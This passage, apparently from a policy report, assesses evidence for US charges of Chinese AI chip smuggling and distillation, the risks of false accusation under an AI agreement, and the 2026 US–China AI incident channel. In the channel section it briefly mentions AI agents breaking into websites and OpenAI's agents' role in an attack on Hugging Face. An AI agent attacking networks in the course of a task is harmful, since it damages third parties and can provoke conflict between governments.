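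C4ADS, an American research group that traces illicit trade, found that a Vietnamese company appeared to have imported servers containing restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and sent similar hardware to Beijing. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range spans about thirteen times the 100,000 chips that could cross Daley's threshold in 23 days. With such an uncertain starting count, monitors would struggle to tell a new violation from earlier smuggling.

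### DeepSeek's computing power

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to PJ Media's *China's $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026). At $2 an hour, that gives the widely quoted $5.6 million. DeepSeek said in its technical report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the full cost of the model.

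In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said on CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred from export to China. He offered no evidence, and his company sold data to DeepSeek's American competitors. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon published an estimate of about 50,000 chips too, but it covered the whole Hopper generation, including chips Nvidia designed for legal sale in China.

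DeepSeek's figure and the larger estimates can all be true. DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 chips, which would have taken about 57 days to complete the reported chip-hours. A company with 50,000 chips could do that with 4 percent of them. An honest declaration of one training run therefore does not show how the company is using its other chips.

The weights study supports DeepSeek's statement that it used Hopper chips for V3, but cannot show whether those chips were legal. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* explains that the H800, the H100 and another Hopper chip leave the same pattern. Nearly two years after Wang's claim, no public evidence had confirmed it.

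### Charges of copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that they had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though their training data included web pages that might contain AI-written text.

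Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

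The American government adopted the charge. A White House memo in April accused entities based mainly in China, and the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander," PC Gamer reported. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claims.

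The accusers had their own interests. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favored export restrictions on China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that others have accused American developers of taking data without permission. But Anthropic is also best placed to see who uses its models, so its interest is a reason to check its records rather than ignore them.

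Those records are probably reliable about how many requests the accounts made. Outsiders have less reason to be confident about who controlled the accounts, because they cannot examine the evidence. The claim about a "core" strategy is weaker still. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's later figures measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. A small set of good examples can improve a model considerably, so the number of exchanges cannot show whether the claim is true.

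The fact that the agencies agree with the companies adds little evidence if the agencies relied on the companies' logs, though OpenAI's logs are at least separate from Anthropic's.

Distillation could also explain why a Chinese model performed better than its declared computation seemed to allow. Some of the computation would have taken place in American data centers, where Claude or another model generated the training data. Anyone who accepts the charge of copying therefore has less reason to infer a secret training run.

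### How the ranking holds up

Later evidence has not shown any of these charges to be wholly false. Good technical evidence now supports one part of the chip charge, access to Blackwells. Support is weak for the further claims about where the chips were, whether anyone broke the law, and how much the Chinese companies depended on copying. False accusations under an AI agreement may likewise come from misinterpreting a real anomaly.

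The disputes support ranking politicization and stovepiping high, because companies with a stake in the outcome supplied much of the evidence and officials withheld the rest. They are weaker evidence about confirmation bias, because outsiders cannot see how analysts reasoned. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion article in a student publication, describes a common American belief that could produce this bias, that China can copy but not innovate. An analyst who holds that belief may take any Chinese advance as a sign of theft or hidden chips, and may miss a violation that depends on a new Chinese method.

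Public checking was also slow. The weights study appeared almost nine months after the official's accusation, and it worked only because the companies had published their weights. Outsiders could not check a secret military model this way.

### Which error would do more harm?

The case for worrying more about missed violations is that a government might discover them too late to respond. Iraq's calutrons were discovered before Iraq had a bomb. A secret AI project could finish sooner, leave less physical evidence and give its owner an advantage the other side could not reverse. A government that complied with the agreement might also have held back its own research in the meantime.

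But a false accusation could destroy the agreement restraining both sides. Suppose ignoring a real violation does 10 units of harm, and wrongly accusing China does 1 unit of harm through embarrassment. Accusing China is then worthwhile if the chance of a violation is above 9 percent. If a false accusation also has a 50 percent chance of ending the agreement, and the open race that follows would do 16 units of harm, the total expected harm of a false accusation is 9 units, which raises the threshold to 47 percent.

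False accusations would probably be the more common error at first, because compliant data centers will produce many discrepancies and the two governments already distrust each other. Missed violations could be more harmful if a small lead is decisive, but nobody has shown that it would be. Either way, a government can set a low threshold for asking questions and a much higher one for making a public accusation, as Tucker proposed after the yellow rain dispute.

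### Which remedies would carry over

The weights study tested its method on known cases and looked for an innocent explanation. Intelligence agencies could require both checks before making an accusation under an AI agreement. They could also remove the country's name from the file, as they did with the Syrian photographs, though prompts written in Chinese would be harder to disguise than a photograph of a reactor. Finding neutral reviewers would also be difficult. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers.

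A red team could take the role of a Chinese laboratory with few American chips and propose ways to cheat. It might suggest using domestic chips or renting data centers, which intelligence collectors could then look for. Averaging independent estimates should also help, but not if every analyst relies on the same company's logs. ACH's scoring rule has done too poorly in trials to recommend here.

Agencies could start testing their analysts' forecasts before any agreement exists. Analysts could privately record the probability that a forthcoming Chinese model will show Blackwell patterns, then check once the company publishes the weights. This would measure their calibration on a technical question, but not on whether a government had violated an agreement. Nobody has tested any of these remedies on judgments about AI compliance.

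### The US–China channel

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which calls the subject "super intelligence", and the Chinese text, which calls it AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

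The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. A government can't pass on a company's warning until it receives one, and OpenAI took days to discover its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack.

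A working channel could still prevent some false accusations. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese network, a prompt warning from Washington and an offer to share records would give Beijing a reason to consider that the attack might have been an accident. The warning would be only modest evidence of that, since a government that had ordered the attack might send one too. Over several years, analysts could also use the messages to estimate how often such accidents happen, which would give them their first base rate.

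The channel would do much less to reveal hidden violations, because it gives neither side a right to inspect anything. It also comes with no limits on AI development that the two sides could discuss. In the 1970s, American and Soviet officials used a private commission to raise compliance questions under their first nuclear arms agreements. The Soviets complained there about shelters that the Americans had put over missile silos during construction, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. The two sides could argue over whether the shelters broke a written ban on deliberate concealment. On AI, the two governments would first have to agree on such a rule.
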